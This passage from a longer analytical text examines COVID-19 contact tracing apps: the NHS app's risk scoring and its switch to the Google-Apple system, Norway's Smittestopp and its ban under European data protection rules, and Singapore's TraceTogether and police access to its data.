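A score of 2.4 does not correspond to any particular chance of infection, and the formula gives no way to tell whether 1.83 is the right threshold. Briers and colleagues proposed to connect scores to probabilities with

P(infected) = 1 − *ν*^*r*

where *r* is a person's total score and *ν* is the chance of escaping infection at a score of 1. If *ν* were 0.99, Alice's 2.4 would mean a risk of about 2.4%. To estimate *ν*, the researchers needed to know both the scores and the later test results of many people. If 50 out of 1,000 people with Alice's score turned out to be infected, for instance, *ν* would be about 0.98 and the risk about 5%. The health service could then move the threshold to wherever it thought the risk justified two weeks of restrictions.

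The same data could have shortened those two weeks. The longer someone goes without symptoms after an encounter, the less likely they are to be infected. If Alice's risk was 10% at first, and she still has no symptoms when half of infected people would have developed them, her risk has fallen to about 5%. This calculation assumes that every infected person eventually has symptoms. Many people with COVID-19 never do, so using it would have released some of them too early.

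Fraser's team wanted the scoring system to learn in this way from its first few weeks. They also suggested adjusting the score for whether a contact happened indoors or outdoors, at home or at work. When NHSX asked how epidemiologists could use a central record of contacts, the team replied that it might help them understand and respond to superspreading, where one person infects many others. The team added that public trust and the number of users mattered more.

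The National Cyber Security Centre, which advised NHSX, argued that a central record would also help to catch false reports. Anyone could claim to have a cough, so a malicious user could send a whole school home by carrying a phone past its classrooms. An implausible pattern might show up in centrally held contact records. But self-reporting had created most of this problem, and requiring a positive test would remove most of it without a central database. Results from Morio and colleagues also suggest that centralised designs are more open to mass false alerts.

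The trial's central data contributed little to tuning the score. To Fraser's knowledge, nobody on the app team had access to the data the app generated, and his group had to estimate the app's effect from Test and Trace records and public case figures. NHSX had taken on the privacy risk of a central database without getting the main scientific benefit.

### The objections

Critics worried most about the record of who had met whom. On 29 April 2020, more than 170 British researchers in security and privacy signed a statement that repeated the warning about mission creep and urged NHSX not to build a database that could identify users who had not reported being infected.

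Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 May that she would start with a decentralised design if she were building an app from scratch, but she did not rule out a centralised one with proper safeguards. Three days later, the committee reported that ministers' assurances about privacy were not enough. It called for an Act of Parliament to limit who could use the data and for what purpose, and to require its deletion. It also said that collecting so much data could not be justified if the app did little to reduce infections. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, declined to legislate, saying that existing law already protected users.

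Under the committee's argument about effectiveness, the developers needed evidence that the score worked before they could collect central data from the whole country, but they needed central data to find out how well it worked. A small trial with outside access to the results could have resolved this, but the Isle of Wight trial did not give outsiders that access.

### The switch to the Google-Apple system

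In June 2020, NHS Test and Trace announced that it would abandon the first app and build a new one on the Google-Apple system. Fraser was not involved in the decision but lists five likely considerations: privacy, the backing of the two companies, difficulty in measuring distance, faults on iPhones, and possibly a preference for a different supplier. When NHSX asked him to model an app that could not reliably connect one iPhone with another, he advised switching if that was the problem, because iPhones made up about half of British smartphones. Such an app would have needed replacing even if nobody had objected to its database.

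The new app launched on 24 September 2020, and more than 10 million people downloaded it in the first week. An official who worked on it said in a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the aim was to put Test and Trace "in the public's pocket". The app also offered local risk warnings, a symptom checker and a way to check in to pubs and other venues.

The new score could use three inputs: the strength of the Bluetooth signal, the length of the encounter, and a rough level for the infected person's infectiousness. Google and Apple considered it a security risk to send the exact number of days since symptoms began, so phones sent only "none", "standard" or "high". Privacy concerns also ruled out recording whether people had met indoors, even though Mark Briers and his team had shown in summer 2020 that phones could detect this. Public Health England wanted the app to match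 manual tracing, so the team calibrated it to the guideline of 15 minutes at two metres. Fraser regards this as a missed chance to test and improve the guideline.

To calculate the new score, the app divided an encounter into windows of up to 30 minutes and multiplied proximity, duration and infectiousness within each (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, 2023). A score of 1 represented 15 minutes at two metres from somebody of standard infectiousness, and high infectiousness multiplied the score by 2.5. The app warned the user if any window scored more than 1.11.

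Because each window had to pass the threshold alone, the app could miss long encounters at a distance. Suppose Alice spends two hours in a room four metres from Bob, who has standard infectiousness. Each half hour scores 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so she gets no warning however long she stays. The first app would have added the two hours together and scored them at up to 7.5, four times its threshold.

### Learning the settings from simulated data

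The Google-Apple system left many of the score's settings to each country's health authority. In April 2021, three researchers at Google examined whether a machine-learning program could choose them better than experts. Murphy, Kumar and Serghiou (2021), in *Risk score learning for COVID-19 contact tracing apps*, used the system's standard formula, which sorts the signal into four bands. For each exposure,

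*R* = (*w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + *w*₃*t*₃ + *w*₄*t*₄) × *v*

where *t*₁ to *t*₄ are the minutes spent in each band, *w*₁ to *w*₄ are the weights of the bands, and *v* is the weight for the infected person's infectiousness level. The chance of infection is then 1 − e^(−*μR*), with *R* summed over all exposures. The program had to learn ten numbers: the three boundaries between the bands, the four weights, two infectiousness weights (the level "none" always counts as zero) and *μ*.

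The researchers had no real data linking exposures to infections, so they simulated it. They created 33,600 encounters covering distances of up to five metres, durations of 5 to 60 minutes, and times from ten days before symptoms to ten days after. The simulated risk fell with distance by the same rule as in the Isle of Wight app. Each user had a random set of encounters, and the training labels showed only whether the user became infected, since a real health authority would not know which encounter was responsible. The researchers also hid some of the infectious encounters, because a phone does not record encounters with people who lack the app.

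In every test, the learned settings had a higher AUC than the Swiss app's settings, which many other countries had copied, and the margin was often large. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random infected person than to a random uninfected one. The learned settings became less accurate as users had more encounters and as the app missed more of them.

The comparison gave the learned settings some advantages. The Swiss settings ignored infectiousness, which mattered in the simulator, and the program's formula had much the same mathematical form as the simulator. When the researchers made the formula and the simulator differ, the learned settings did worse but still beat the Swiss ones. The researchers left out the considerable noise in real Bluetooth signals.

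Murphy and colleagues also left privacy aside. Training on real people would require combining their exposures with their test results, and they write that doing this on a central server might require extra protection such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result. That protection could make the learned settings less accurate. The Google-Apple system had removed the central database from contact tracing, but a health authority that wanted to learn how to score risk from its own users' data would need some central data again.

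### The update that Apple and Google refused

The new app let people check in at a pub or restaurant by scanning a poster. The phone kept the list of visits, and users could get a warning if an infected person had been there on the same day. Fraser thinks the feature encouraged people to install the app, but that the health service used it too little because a manual contact tracer first had to interview the infected person. An obvious improvement was to let users send the list themselves. *The NHS COVID-19 app* (2020), the data protection assessment for an August trial, states that this option would first need a review of its legality, proportionality and effect on privacy.

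In April 2021, as pubs in England were reopening outdoors, the government prepared an update that would ask people who tested positive to upload the list of venues they had visited. Apple and Google refused to distribute it because such a list fell under the ban on location data in their terms. The government postponed the feature, and people continued to use the previous version.

Two companies had enforced a privacy rule on an elected government. The rule was stricter than British law, which would probably have let users consent to sharing the list. A year earlier, Parliament's committee had asked for a statute limiting what the app could do, and ministers had refused. The limit that stopped them was in the terms of a software licence. It protected users whatever their government wanted, and it applied equally in countries with weak courts. But British voters could not change it, and no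 judge or regulator had weighed it against the benefit of warning people sooner.

The rule also applied only to apps that used the Google-Apple system. Scotland had a separate app for checking in to venues, so its health service could receive the same information without breaking the terms. Keeping the apps separate still gave some protection, because a single app that recorded both close contacts and venues could have made it easier to work out where an infection had happened and who was involved.

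### Testing the score on seven million contacts

The second app sent some data to a central server for evaluation. Every phone sent a daily report of how the app was working. When a user received a warning, the phone also sent one anonymous packet for each risky window, with its date, duration and estimated proximity. If the user reported a positive test within 14 days of the exposure, the phone sent the same packets again, marked as positive. Ferretti and colleagues matched the two sets to find which exposures had preceded an infection.

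Researchers analysed about 7 million warnings from April 2021 to February 2022, covering 23 million hours of exposure. About 240,000 of the people warned, or 3.4%, later reported a positive test. The app's data packets contained no user number, so the researchers had to work out which ones came from the same person. Each packet listed the phone's model and operating system and the user's postcode district and local authority. If only one person with a given combination of these details had received a warning on a given day, all matching packets from that day had to be theirs. This let the researchers keep 60% of the packets.

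The method also shows a weakness in the privacy design. The phone sent its packets separately so that nobody could link them, but their details were distinctive enough to link most of them. Somebody with access to the server who knew a neighbour's phone model might have been able to identify that neighbour's exposures. The packets did not reveal who the infected contact was, and the UK Health Security Agency controls access to the data for privacy reasons.

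The score predicted infection well for a formula with so few inputs. Ferretti and colleagues modelled each person's chance of escaping infection as the product of their chances of escaping it in each window, and included a background risk from contacts the app had missed. They sorted the windows into eight groups by score and estimated each group's risk separately, to avoid assuming how risk varied with the score. The chance of a reported infection was proportional to the score, rising by 0.3 percentage points per unit. For short exposures, it rose by 1.1 percentage points per hour.

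The length of an exposure affected the risk of infection more than the 15-minute guideline implied. The median exposure lasted 40 minutes, but the median exposure that led to an infection lasted six hours, and 82% of infections came from exposures of more than an hour. Contacts of at least eight hours in one day, mostly between people in the same household, made up 6% of contacts and 41% of infections. A threshold of one hour would have kept more than 80% of the benefit of tracing and asked far fewer people to quarantine. In a single week of July 2021, manual tracing and the app together issued more than 1.5 million quarantine requests.

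The researchers also trained machine-learning classifiers on the scores together with the date, region and local infection rate. These predicted barely better than duration and local infection rate alone, which gave an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This is useful evidence on data minimisation, because the classifiers had access to everything the app collected. The results leave open whether COVI's questions about symptoms and illnesses would have helped, because the NHS app did not ask users to share that information for scoring. Ferretti and colleagues believe that information on the setting, ventilation and immunity could improve the predictions significantly.

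The figures understate the true risks, because many infected people did not get tested or did not report the result. People who knew a close contact was infected may also have been more likely to get tested. The packets covered only windows above the threshold, so the study could not measure how many infections came from contacts the app scored below it.

These results weaken the case for the Isle of Wight database. Briers and colleagues had wanted to link scores with infections, and the second app did this with anonymous packets and no record of who had met whom. It could not supply the contact network, which holds clues to superspreading. The analysis also came too late to help, as the paper appeared in December 2023, almost two years after the last warning it covered. The threshold stayed at 1.11 throughout the study period. The researchers think a prepared team could do the same work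 within weeks of a new outbreak.

### What the Covid-19 Inquiry heard and found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) opened three weeks of hearings on testing, tracing and isolation on 12 May 2025. In his written statement, Fraser described the NHS app as one of the few contact tracing apps that had collected enough data to show whether it worked. His colleagues had worked out with the Information Commissioner's office and an independent ethics group how much anonymous data they could collect.

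To estimate the benefit, Fraser's team compared neighbouring areas that had similar case numbers before the launch but different numbers of app users afterwards. They also modelled the effect from the number of warnings and the infections that followed. The comparison gave an estimate of 8,700 deaths prevented in the first three months, and the model gave 4,200. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* estimates that the app prevented about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year, with a plausible range of 4,600 to 13,000 deaths. Average use over that year was only 25%. Researchers who had advised on the app produced these estimates, and Fraser accepts that only a team close to its data system could have done so rigorously. Developing the app cost £76 million, according to *Identifying Barriers to the Adoption of Digital Contact Tracing Apps in England*,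 an interview study with professionals who worked on the pandemic response.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* on 19 November 2026. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news summary, reports the Inquiry's finding that the apps were hard to use for some people, particularly those with little access to digital technology. The Inquiry made nine recommendations, including better data collection and a UK-wide test, trace and isolate system with reliable financial support. Fraser reports that an average of 16% of people used the app in the tenth of local areas with the lowest use, compared with 35% in the tenth with the highest. Vaccination was more even, at 56% and 75%, even though the vaccination programme had to record who had received a dose and the app did not record who its users were.

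## Norway's Smittestopp and the European rules on separate purposes

England gave up its central database after testing it on one island, but Norway had already launched a centralised app nationwide. Smittestopp ("infection stop") came out on 16 April 2020 and sent its users' locations and contacts to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health (NIPH), which wanted the data to warn people and to study the epidemic. Five days later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, adopted guidelines that conflicted with much of this design. By mid-June, the Norwegian regulator had announced that it intended to ban the app.

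### What the European guidelines asked for

The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2020 on the use of location data and contact tracing tools* (2020) are not legally binding, but regulators treat them as good practice. They matter in Norway because it applies the GDPR despite being outside the EU.

An app can be voluntary without using consent as its legal basis. The EDPB thought the most suitable basis for a health authority was its task in the public interest, provided that a law defined the task. The law should name who was responsible for the data, state the purpose and limit any further use. An authority could still rely on consent, but only if people could refuse without being disadvantaged.

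The EDPB was stricter about purposes. It called large-scale monitoring of people's contacts a grave intrusion, acceptable only with "voluntary adoption by the users for each of the respective purposes". Warning people and modelling the epidemic were different purposes, so users had to be able to accept the first and refuse the second. The EDPB also said tracing apps did not need location data, because Bluetooth could detect who had been close to whom. It warned that nobody can fully anonymise a record of one person's movements over a long period, even after removing details.

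Several points concern the algorithm that decides whom to warn:

- Independent experts should be able to audit it and should review it regularly, and the source code should be public.
- Qualified health staff should supervise it closely, because it cannot know, for example, that a cashier was wearing protective equipment.
- Advice on what to do next should not come solely from automated processing.
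- The authority must be able to adjust the risk calculation as knowledge of the virus improves, and to correct wrong results where this is technically possible.

A predictor like COVI's would have been hard to reconcile with these rules. Publishing a neural network lets experts test it but does not show them why a particular person was advised to stay at home. COVI was also meant to change its advice automatically, with no health worker involved.

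The annex to the guidelines poses a larger problem for proactive tracing, which depends on messages from people without a test result. Under the annex, data should leave users' phones only when they have tested positive and agree to share it, or when the phone asks the server whether its owner was exposed. The annex also allows an app to collect health data beyond what is strictly necessary only if users can decline, and only to help decide whether to inform them. An optional question about a cough could meet these conditions, but using the answer to train a model could not. The EDPB described the annex as general guidance and allowed for other lawful designs. A European version of COVI would therefore not have been automatically illegal, but its developers would have had to justify each departure from the annex.

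### What Smittestopp collected

Smittestopp's legal basis was *Forskrift om digital smittesporing og epidemikontroll i anledning utbrudd av Covid-19* (2020), a regulation that the Norwegian health ministry (Helse- og omsorgsdepartementet) prepared and the government adopted on 27 March. The ministry considered relying on consent but decided against it, because people might feel pressured in a crisis and might not understand the consequences of being tracked. It relied on the public interest instead, and told NIPH not to word its information as if users were consenting. This choice of legal basis matched the EDPB's later advice, but users could decide only whether to install the app, and that one decision covered every use of their data.

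The regulation had some strong safeguards. It was to expire on 1 December 2020, and NIPH had to delete location data after 30 days. Nobody could use the data to check whether an individual was following the rules or pass it to the police, insurers or employers, even with the user's agreement.

Smittestopp had two purposes: to find and advise people who might be infected, and to monitor the population to follow the epidemic and judge the effect of control measures. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health (NIPH) added research as a further use in its impact assessment, although neither the regulation governing the app nor the information for users mentioned it, according to *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021), an article by a legal researcher at the University of Oslo. Before the launch, Norway's national research ethics committee had advised NIPH to separate the two purposes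 and ask for consent to the monitoring, which the committee regarded as research.

The regulator, Datatilsynet, described what the app collected in its notice of an intended temporary ban, *Varsel om vedtak om midlertidig forbud mot å behandle personopplysninger* (12 June 2020). Each phone recorded its position, altitude and speed by GPS. It also recorded the identifiers of other users' phones within Bluetooth range, the start and end of each contact, and the signal strength. About once an hour it sent these records to a central store, along with data such as the user's phone number and age. NIPH defined a close contact as 15 minutes within two metres, but also collected shorter contacts and contacts up to about ten metres away, in case the definition changed.

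Smittestopp uploaded every user's contacts daily, whereas in designs like ROBERT, which are also centralised, a phone uploads its contacts only after its user tests positive. Amnesty International's *Bahrain, Kuwait and Norway contact tracing apps among most dangerous for privacy* (2020) reports a technical analysis of 11 apps from Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. Amnesty's researchers put Smittestopp among the three most alarming because it sent GPS positions to a central server live or nearly live. Registration with a phone number also made it easy for the authorities to link the positions to a person.

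This comparison covers what the software could do, but the three countries used their apps differently. Bahrain required people in home quarantine to wear a bracelet that tracked them through the app, and those who refused could go to prison. Norway's regulation forbade checking on individuals, but the health ministry could change that regulation, and the central store already contained the information needed for such checks.

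### Too much data for too little use

NIPH collected far more data than it could use. It tested the warnings in only three municipalities, Drammen, Trondheim and Tromsø, but promoted the app nationwide and collected data from users in the other 353. For the second purpose, it had no working system to anonymise and analyse the data. Over three weeks it gathered 9 billion GPS positions that it did not use, according to *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem*. NIPH had finished its impact assessment only three days before the launch, too late to influence the app's design.

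Datatilsynet began its argument with necessity. Under data minimisation, data must help to achieve a stated purpose, not just be practical or desirable to have, and an organisation with several purposes has to show this for each one. Datatilsynet added that the intrusion happens when the data is collected, so users lost just as much privacy while the warnings and the analysis were unfinished.

NIPH used GPS because phones often failed to register each other by Bluetooth in March 2020, and combining the two signals on a server could compensate. An expert group that the ministry had appointed to examine the app's code agreed that there had been few good alternatives at the start. By June, however, at least 13 EU countries had developed apps that used only Bluetooth, and Datatilsynet concluded that NIPH had not shown that GPS was strictly necessary for warnings. NIPH also pointed out that the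 EDPB accepted centralised designs. Datatilsynet replied that NIPH had misread the guidelines, which allow a central server to receive contacts only after a confirmed infection and with the user's agreement.

Datatilsynet's second argument was proportionality, the requirement that the benefit justify the intrusion. NIPH estimated that between 50 and 550 people in Norway were infected at the time, at most about 0.01% of the population. The app had 592,924 active users, just under 14% of people over 16. If infections were spread evenly, between about 6 and 60 users had the virus. In the test municipalities, NIPH could compare the app's tracing with manual tracing for only 28 people, too few to adjust the algorithm so that it identified the right contacts. Datatilsynet held that earlier assessments by NIPH and the ministry were not enough, because an app's benefit has to justify its intrusion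 for as long as the app runs.

Users also could not exercise their rights properly, because the online service for seeing their own data had not worked since the launch and NIPH had no manual alternative. Datatilsynet's director, Bjørn Erik Thon, said in a statement in the EDPB's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020) that the app's legality "hinges on its public benefit". According to the letter, the ban could end if NIPH documented a greater benefit or changed substantial parts of the app, and a drastic change in infections might also alter the assessment.

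### The institute's defence

NIPH announced on 15 June that it would stop collecting data and delete what it had. Its director, Camilla Stoltenberg, disagreed with the regulator and warned that Norway was losing time in preparing for the next wave (NIPH (2020)). She argued that the app was hard to test while there were few infections, but that more would come and it would then be too late to start. In its formal reply of 24 June, which DataGuidance's *Norway* summarises, NIPH maintained that it had collected only necessary data and that Datatilsynet was wrong to say NIPH had no way to anonymise the data.

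The evidence on that last point is mixed. On 1 June NIPH told the regulator that the analysis system was not in place and that it had no results to report. Two weeks later it cited first analyses showing that people had begun to keep less distance from each other around 10 May. NIPH may have got part of the system working in between.

Stoltenberg's argument about preparation weakens the part of the regulator's case that relied on low infection rates, because an authority cannot build a warning system in the middle of a wave, and the epidemic did return. But preparing for it did not require continuous GPS records from nearly 600,000 people. The expert group had recommended testing with volunteers' data, and thought that NIPH should not have offered the app outside the test municipalities before finishing validation. Datatilsynet's other objections, to GPS, unused data and bundled purposes,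 would have applied at any level of infection.

In June, Parliament decided that the next version of the app must separate the purposes. Datatilsynet imposed the temporary ban in July, although NIPH had already stopped the app, and the health authorities officially cancelled it in September.

### Why bundling matters for a trained model

The expert group estimated that warnings needed well over half the population to use the app, while data from as little as 10% might be enough for research. About 11% of the whole population actively used Smittestopp. By the group's estimate, this might have been enough for research, but there was no working software to do the research. For warnings, 11% was far too few, since they could have covered only about 1.2% of contacts.

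An app that trains a model on its users' data has the same two needs. Its warnings work best with as many users as possible, but those users' data can stay on their phones. Training the model requires detailed records in one place, matched with later test results, but only from some users. An app that bundles the two collects detailed records from everyone, and it can lose people who would accept only the warnings. The expert group believed that a separate choice would bring in more users without harming the research, which needed data from only a few of them. COVI's developers had reached a similar position when they made sharing training data optional.

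One argument for bundling the purposes is that it would reduce the bias among volunteers that COVI's developers had expected. But Smittestopp's users were volunteers too, so bundling would have left much of this bias in place. A compulsory app would avoid it, but the EDPB rejected making apps compulsory.

The other argument is that training is part of warning. A developer could say that users want accurate warnings and that the model cannot give them without training data. NIPH made a similar argument for keeping location data for 30 days. Only the last 14 days were relevant for tracing, but it said it needed the rest for validation. The EDPB also wanted authorities to be able to adjust the risk calculation, which requires some evidence. But Datatilsynet's test would still apply, and a developer would have to show that training needed each type of data from each user. That is difficult when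 a sample would do, and harder still before the model has been shown to be useful. Low infection rates add a further problem, because the developer collects everyone's contacts but gets hardly any positive examples to learn from.

The expert group suggested avoiding central collection by having each phone summarise its own data and add random noise before uploading it. The group thought the data would be just as useful for studying movement patterns. That does not show the method would work for training a model to predict individual infections, which is a more demanding use.

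Human supervision can also conflict with privacy. To help limit who saw the data, the ministry wanted as little human involvement as possible in the technical system. In *Digital smittesporing med Smittestopp*, the Norwegian Institute of Public Health (FHI) said it planned to send the warnings by text message without manual review once testing was complete. The EDPB accepted automatic notices of exposure but wanted a person available when a user asked for advice. A model that gives graded advice every day would need many more such people.

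### The replacement

NIPH launched a new app, also called Smittestopp, on 21 December 2020. It used the Google-Apple system and code from the Danish app. Parliament had asked for two separate purposes, but the new app had only one, and NIPH did not offer users the option to share data for analysis.

The legal basis was now consent, which the ministry had rejected in March. NIPH argued that the app was a tool for users to trace their own contacts and not an exercise of public authority. The Oslo article disputes this, because health authorities promoted the app as one of their measures against the epidemic, and users confirmed a positive test through the national identity system and the state register of infections. Denmark had a regulation for its version of the app. The article argues that relying on consent removes decisions about purposes and data from public debate and lets individuals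 only accept or refuse.

By October 2021 people had downloaded the new app just over a million times, but only 5,664 had used it to warn others, about 2.7% of the 210,239 people registered as infected since the launch. Nobody knows how many received a warning. According to the Oslo article, the app was harmless but probably useless, and the law would have allowed a less cautious one, since infected people in Norway already had a legal duty to help identify their contacts. The caution was partly due to distrust left by the first app.

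### Does a decentralised design settle the matter?

Germany's Corona-Warn-App also used the Google-Apple system and relied on users' consent. Rainer Rehak and Christian Kühne helped write an independent data protection impact assessment of such an app in April 2020. In *The processing goes far beyond "the app"* (2022), they reviewed which of the assessment's findings still applied to the German app. They considered a decentralised design much better for data protection than a central one, but found that it left several problems unsolved.

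The system was not anonymous. Everything on a phone is information about its owner. Only people who have tested positive upload keys, so an upload is health data, and the server's operator can see the IP address it comes from. Rehak and Kühne proposed dividing the work between two independent operators. One would receive the uploads and remove the addresses, and the other would publish the keys without seeing where they came from. Both would have to be unable to log which address sent which keys, and the law would have to protect the publishing operator from demands to hand over data.

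They also doubted that people could freely consent when the Robert Koch Institute, a federal authority, ran the app. They argued that a law should define the app's purposes and forbid employers or event organisers from requiring it. Users could not challenge a false alert, for instance when Bluetooth had registered a neighbour through a wall, even though it could lead them to quarantine needlessly. Apple and Google controlled the software that matched contacts, and no authority had checked that software.

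Rehak and Kühne analysed what could go wrong but did not show that the institute had logged addresses or that either company had misused contact data. For a binary app the remaining risk is fairly small, since the server never receives the contacts of healthy users. Their concern about the platforms was reasonable, because Google's logging error exposed tracing data to other apps.

These problems would be larger for a risk model. In a decentralised proactive app, anyone whose risk estimate changed would send an upload, so IP addresses could link much of the population to changes in their health. Users would also receive less certain advice and have more reason to contest it. Decentralisation doesn't settle whether developers may collect training data, because a model that runs on the phone still has to be trained on people's records.

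### Pseudonymised training data after September 2025

Developers usually propose to train on pseudonymised records. The 2020 guidelines stated that the GDPR covers such data, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave a more qualified answer on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español and passed them on in pseudonymised form. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had not properly informed these people. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, and the CJEU set that judgment aside (CJEU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025)).

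Whether pseudonymised data counts as personal data now depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned (Inside Privacy, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*). A record can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key to the codes but not for one that has only the codes. However, whether an organisation must tell people about the recipients of their data depends on its own position when it collects the data, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). *EDPS v SRB* concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same words as the GDPR (Baker Botts, *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*).

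A health institute might collect records from an app's users, replace the users' names with codes, and send the records to a university that trains a model. The institute can still identify everyone, so the GDPR applies to it in full. It needs a legal basis for sending the records, must respect the purposes it gave users, and must tell users about the university when it collects their data. The university may have no duties under the GDPR if it has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

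This could make it easier for outside researchers to train a model, but it would not have helped Smittestopp. NIPH held the phone numbers itself, so the ruling would not have changed its obligations or justified bundling the purposes. Sharing the GPS records without the numbers would hardly have helped either, since a record of where a phone spends each night usually shows where its owner lives. COVI's planned packets contained no map locations, so they would have had a better chance of not counting as personal data for a recipient. The two-operator arrangement that Rehak and Kühne proposed also looks more useful after the ruling. An operator that never sees an IP address could argue that the infection keys it publishes are not personal data in its hands, while the operator that removes the addresses would remain fully bound by the GDPR.

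## Singapore's TraceTogether and police access to contact data

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a Bluetooth contact tracing app, in March 2020. Ministers promised that only contact tracers would use its data, but Singapore had no rule like the regulation behind Norway's first tracing app, which forbade passing data to the police. In January 2021, when more than three quarters of residents had joined, the government told Parliament that the police could also obtain TraceTogether data.

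### What TraceTogether recorded

TraceTogether was a binary contact tracing app. Each phone kept an encrypted list of the other users it had been near and deleted entries after 25 days. The app did not record locations. If Bob tested positive, the health ministry sent him a PIN, and once he entered it, his phone uploaded the list. The ministry's contact tracers then used the list to find Alice and the other users on it.

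Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, described TraceTogether as a "hybrid system" in an interview quoted in The Star's *Singapore contract trace app is opt-in 'as long as possible'* (2020). Contact lists stayed on phones, as in a decentralised design, but the ministry learned whom an infected user had met. Users registered a mobile number, and from June 2020 also a national identity number, so that tracers could identify contacts faster.

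The app worked poorly on iPhones, which suspended its Bluetooth scanning when it was in the background. The government therefore also gave out the TraceTogether Token, a small device that did the same job without a phone. The token had no GPS or internet connection, according to the *Factsheet* of Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (2020), so an infected user had to hand it over before anyone could read its data.

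A second system, SafeEntry, recorded when people entered and left buildings. Tracers used TraceTogether to list a patient's close contacts and SafeEntry to list the places the patient had been. After an outbreak at Tan Tock Seng Hospital in 2021, they sent more than 18,000 text messages to people who had checked in at places patients had visited. TraceTogether alone could not show where someone had been, but the government also had the SafeEntry records.

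By November 2020, TraceTogether had helped to identify about 25,000 close contacts, of whom 160 (0.6%) later tested positive, according to *TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2020), a reply by Singapore's Ministry of Health. The ministry also credited the app with cutting the time needed to find and isolate a contact from four days to less than two.

### From a voluntary app to an entry requirement

In May 2020 Balakrishnan said that the app would remain voluntary for "as long as possible". On 5 June he told Parliament, "This data is only used for contact tracing." In the same speech, published as *TraceTogether Programme* (Balakrishnan, 2020), he explained that the government had not made the app compulsory because it did not work equally well on all phones, an obstacle that the token removed.

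In August the government began trials at selected venues where visitors could check in only with the app or token. On 20 October it announced that this rule would cover workplaces, schools, shopping malls and restaurants by the end of the year. *Enable Further Safer Reopening With SafeEntry And TraceTogether Programme* (2020), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists the other check-in methods the government would end, such as scanning a venue's code with an ordinary phone camera. When an opposition MP asked why the government was making TraceTogether compulsory, the health ministry answered that it required only visitors who chose to go to certain places to use it, not all residents at all times. Few people can choose not to go to work or school, so this was close to a general requirement. Unlike China's health codes, the check-in did not turn people away because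 of a risk rating.

The rule took effect nationwide on 17 May 2021, later than planned, according to the same ministry's *TraceTogether-Only SafeEntry Brought Forward To 17 May 2021* (2021). But people had known since October 2020 that they would soon need the app or token, and the government had made reopening conditional on at least 70% of the population joining. Participation rose from about half the population in early December 2020 to 70% on 21 December.

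### The statement in Parliament

On 4 January 2021, Christopher de Souza, a member of Parliament, asked whether the police could use the data. Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, replied that the police could "obtain any data, including TraceTogether (TT) data" for criminal investigations (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). This contradicted the assurance of the previous June. The programme changed its online privacy statement the same day.

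Balakrishnan told Parliament the next day, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," referring to the Criminal Procedure Code (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). He gave a fuller account in February, which the Singapore news site Mothership (2021) summarised. A member of the public had asked him in late October whether he was sure the police would not use the data in murder cases. His staff checked and told him that the Code applied and that the police had already asked for the data once. An internal review followed, beginning about a month before De Souza submitted his question in early December.

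Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, told Parliament that some people suspected the government of holding back the information until 70% had joined. Balakrishnan's account does not show that, and he said he had always intended to correct the record. But the government left a false assurance in place for about two months while pressing people to join. At the end of October, almost 3 million people, a little over half the population, had the app or token. By 5 January, participation was 78%.

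### Why the promise failed

Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code lets a police officer order somebody to hand over data that the officer considers "necessary or desirable" for an investigation, according to Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?*. The section does not list types of data. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, told Parliament that the power applied to any information in a person's possession unless another written law excluded it, as recorded in Singh's *Clarification by Minister for Foreign Affairs (TraceTogether)* (2021). No law excluded TraceTogether data, and a minister's promise could not exclude it.

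The app encrypted the contact list and stored it on the user's own phone, which protected it from hackers and from routine collection by officials, but the police could still order a suspect or witness to hand over the phone or token. Tan later said they would probably approach witnesses first, to avoid tipping off suspects. Investigators would then have learned whom an innocent person had met, although none of those contacts had agreed to it.

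Bluetooth lists would be much less useful to the police under the Google-Apple system, because no authority can connect a code to a name. Investigators would also have to get the other person's keys, for instance by seizing their phone. TraceTogether had to link codes to people so that tracers could call contacts, and that link was equally useful to investigators.

Balakrishnan said there would have been no debate if he had added "subject to prevailing legislation" in June. The caveat would have made his statement accurate, but few users would have understood from it that the police could read their contact data.

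### The arguments about police access

The government defended police access with examples of serious crimes. Shanmugam asked MPs to imagine a murder in which the police decided not to look at a token that held relevant information. He thought the victim's family would be outraged, and that somebody might even take the police to court for failing to use their powers. Tan described a terrorist attack after which contact data could help find accomplices before they struck again. Balakrishnan gave the example of a kidnapped child whose parents had found the token. Ministers also pointed out that the police could already obtain bank and phone records, which are at least as sensitive.

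These examples were hypothetical, and the one real case was less persuasive. The police requested TraceTogether data for a murder in May 2020 but learned nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app, Tan (2021) told Parliament in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*. They had not requested data again by April 2022, according to Shanmugam (2022) in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*. A careful criminal could also easily avoid the app by leaving the phone at home or switching off Bluetooth.

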